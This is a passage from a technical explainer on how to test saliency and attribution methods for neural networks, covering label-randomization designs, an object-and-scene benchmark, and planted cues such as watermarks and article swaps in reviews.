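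For photographs, they paired an image from one group of five classes, such as espresso and banana, with an image from another, such as baboon and payphone. Only the first group determined the label. After fine-tuning, a ResNet18 had positive scores only on the relevant photograph with either method, while an untrained network and a pretrained one without fine-tuning had positive scores on both. The fine-tuned network was about 77% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing.

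These results rest on a few examples judged by eye. Yona and Greenfeld were also mainly interested in the parameter randomization test, so most of their comparisons are with untrained networks. Their criterion averages over the tasks that an image could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[E(f_t, x) - E(f', x)\big] \Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $f_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $f'$ is an untrained one, and $\Pr(t \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ came from task $t$. For example, an ordinary digit could come from MNIST or from a task in which half of the digits are missing their bottom half and the network has to detect which ones. On the first task, the Guided Backpropagation map is nearly the same as the untrained network's, but on the second it clearly differs, so the average is not zero. A method can usually pass with one well-chosen task, which helps explain why Yona and Greenfeld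 doubt that such tests can rank methods.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger version with numerical scores. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, onto scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, so the object provides no information about the scene, or the scene about the object. One ResNet-50 learned the objects and another the scenes. Removing each part of the images confirmed that the networks relied on different things:

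| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The object's pixels should therefore score higher in the object network's maps. Yang and Kim scaled each map from 0 to 1, averaged the scores inside the object over all correctly classified images, and subtracted the scene network's average from the object network's. GradCAM had the largest difference of any saliency method. TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept such as "dog" and does not produce a map, did slightly better.

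A graded version put a dog in every image of one scene class, then of two, and so on up to all ten. Removing the dog reduced the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only that class had dogs, but only from 95% to 93% when every class had them. The GradCAM and TCAV scores closely followed this decline in the dog's importance, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed and always showed the dog's outline.

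This seems to contradict Yona and Greenfeld, whose Guided Backpropagation maps clearly followed the relevant object. Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over the object's pixels, which favours methods with broad, smooth maps, such as GradCAM. Suppose one method gives every pixel in the dog a score of 0.8 for the object network and 0.1 for the scene network, a difference of 0.7. Another highlights only the outline, a tenth of the dog's pixels, scoring them 0.8 for the object network and 0 for the scene network. Its average difference is only 0.08, although it separates the two networks perfectly. Averaging does not explain why the dog's outline was visible in Guided Backpropagation's maps at every stage of the graded version, and that visibility is evidence against the method on these images. Yang and Kim also fine-tuned all their networks from the same ImageNet checkpoint, so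 the networks shared features from the start.

The edge detector that goes blank for inaccurate networks passes the ordinary label test but fails this one, because both networks are accurate and it would give them identical maps. The design needs only two normally trained networks, though training each from several seeds would show how much the maps vary when the labels stay the same. The main difficulty is obtaining the images, since few real datasets have two sets of labels that are independent of each other and depend on different parts of the image. Researchers usually have to construct such a dataset. A method that distinguishes a pasted dog from a bedroom might still fail on subtler features.

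### Random labels with a planted cue

Even when two networks learn different tasks, someone has to check what each relies on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) criticizes earlier benchmarks on this point. In a 2020 dataset that paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds, the supposedly correct map highlighted only the background. But a network trained on it could classify the images from the animal, the background or both, so nobody could say which map was correct. The paper raises a similar objection to Yang and Kim, since a network that classifies scenes can always ignore the dog. The fall from 97% to 78% shows that Yang and Kim's network did use the dog to some extent, but not how much the map should highlight it.

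Their solution is to randomize the labels first and then give the network something new to learn.

1. Take two classes, and keep each label with probability $r$ or switch it otherwise. At $r = 0.5$, the images contain no information about their new labels.
2. Alter part of every image that now has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark.
3. Train a network and measure its accuracy on new images prepared in the same way.
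4. Calculate the share of the map's total absolute score that falls in the altered region.

A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% at $r = 0.5$. In that case, the chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images by luck is about $10^{-44}$. So a network that exceeds 95% must be using the planted cue, and it does not need to memorize anything to do so, unlike a network in the label test.

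The region has to include every place where a cue could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can recognize a negative image by the empty space at the top, and a map that highlights this space is then correct.

The image experiments used photographs of easily confused bird species and a ResNet-34 with random initial weights. The cues were watermarks, blurring, pixel noise and changes in brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and the researchers computed five kinds of map for these. The best method was SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The altered region covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have placed 40% of its total score there. SHAP averaged 69%, about halfway from random to perfect. It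 did much better with some cues than with others, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

Zhou and colleagues expect a good map to put nearly 100% of its score in the region, which may be too strict for some cues. A network can better detect that part of a photograph has been brightened by comparing that part with its surroundings, since the whole scene may have been bright to begin with. The surroundings contain no information about the label on their own, but a correct map would highlight them if the network used them. Watermarks are a fairer test because a network can recognize them without looking elsewhere.

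The same paper varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1, which combines the planted cue with partial shuffling. Shapley values give a range for the cue's share of the credit. For a network with perfect accuracy, the share is at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when 80% of the original labels remain. As expected, SHAP's score for watermarks fell as $r$ increased, but even SHAP showed no such trend with the other cues.

The design also works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Some researchers explain such networks by their attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review. The articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, slightly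 more than their 7.9% share of the words.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues planted a cue without randomizing any labels. They trained networks to detect one chemical group in molecules as a second group appeared alongside it increasingly often, then tested whether the maps began to highlight both groups. Maps from CAM and Integrated Gradients did so most consistently. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes the whole setting synthetic. This gives more control, but the paper acknowledges that the setting may look primitive compared with real data and networks.

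A first check with a planted cue takes relatively little compute because it requires training only one network per cue. Zhou and colleagues recommend running this test before explaining a real model. Someone who worries that a cancer classifier relies on hospital timestamps could randomize the diagnoses, add timestamps to the scans now labeled positive, retrain, and see whether the planned saliency method finds them. If it doesn't, that would be a good reason to choose another method. Success would be encouraging for timestamps, but less so for cues that weren't tested, such as a faint texture.

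| Design | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Many permutations | Which scores are too high to be chance if the labels are unrelated to the inputs? | 100 or more retrained models |
| Partial shuffling | How much of the input-label relationship must disappear before the maps change? | Several networks at each level of shuffling |
| Second meaningful labelling | Do the maps follow what each network learned when both networks are accurate? | Images with two independent sets of labels |
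| Random labels with a planted cue | Does the method highlight a feature that the network must be using? | An artificial cue, and one network for each |
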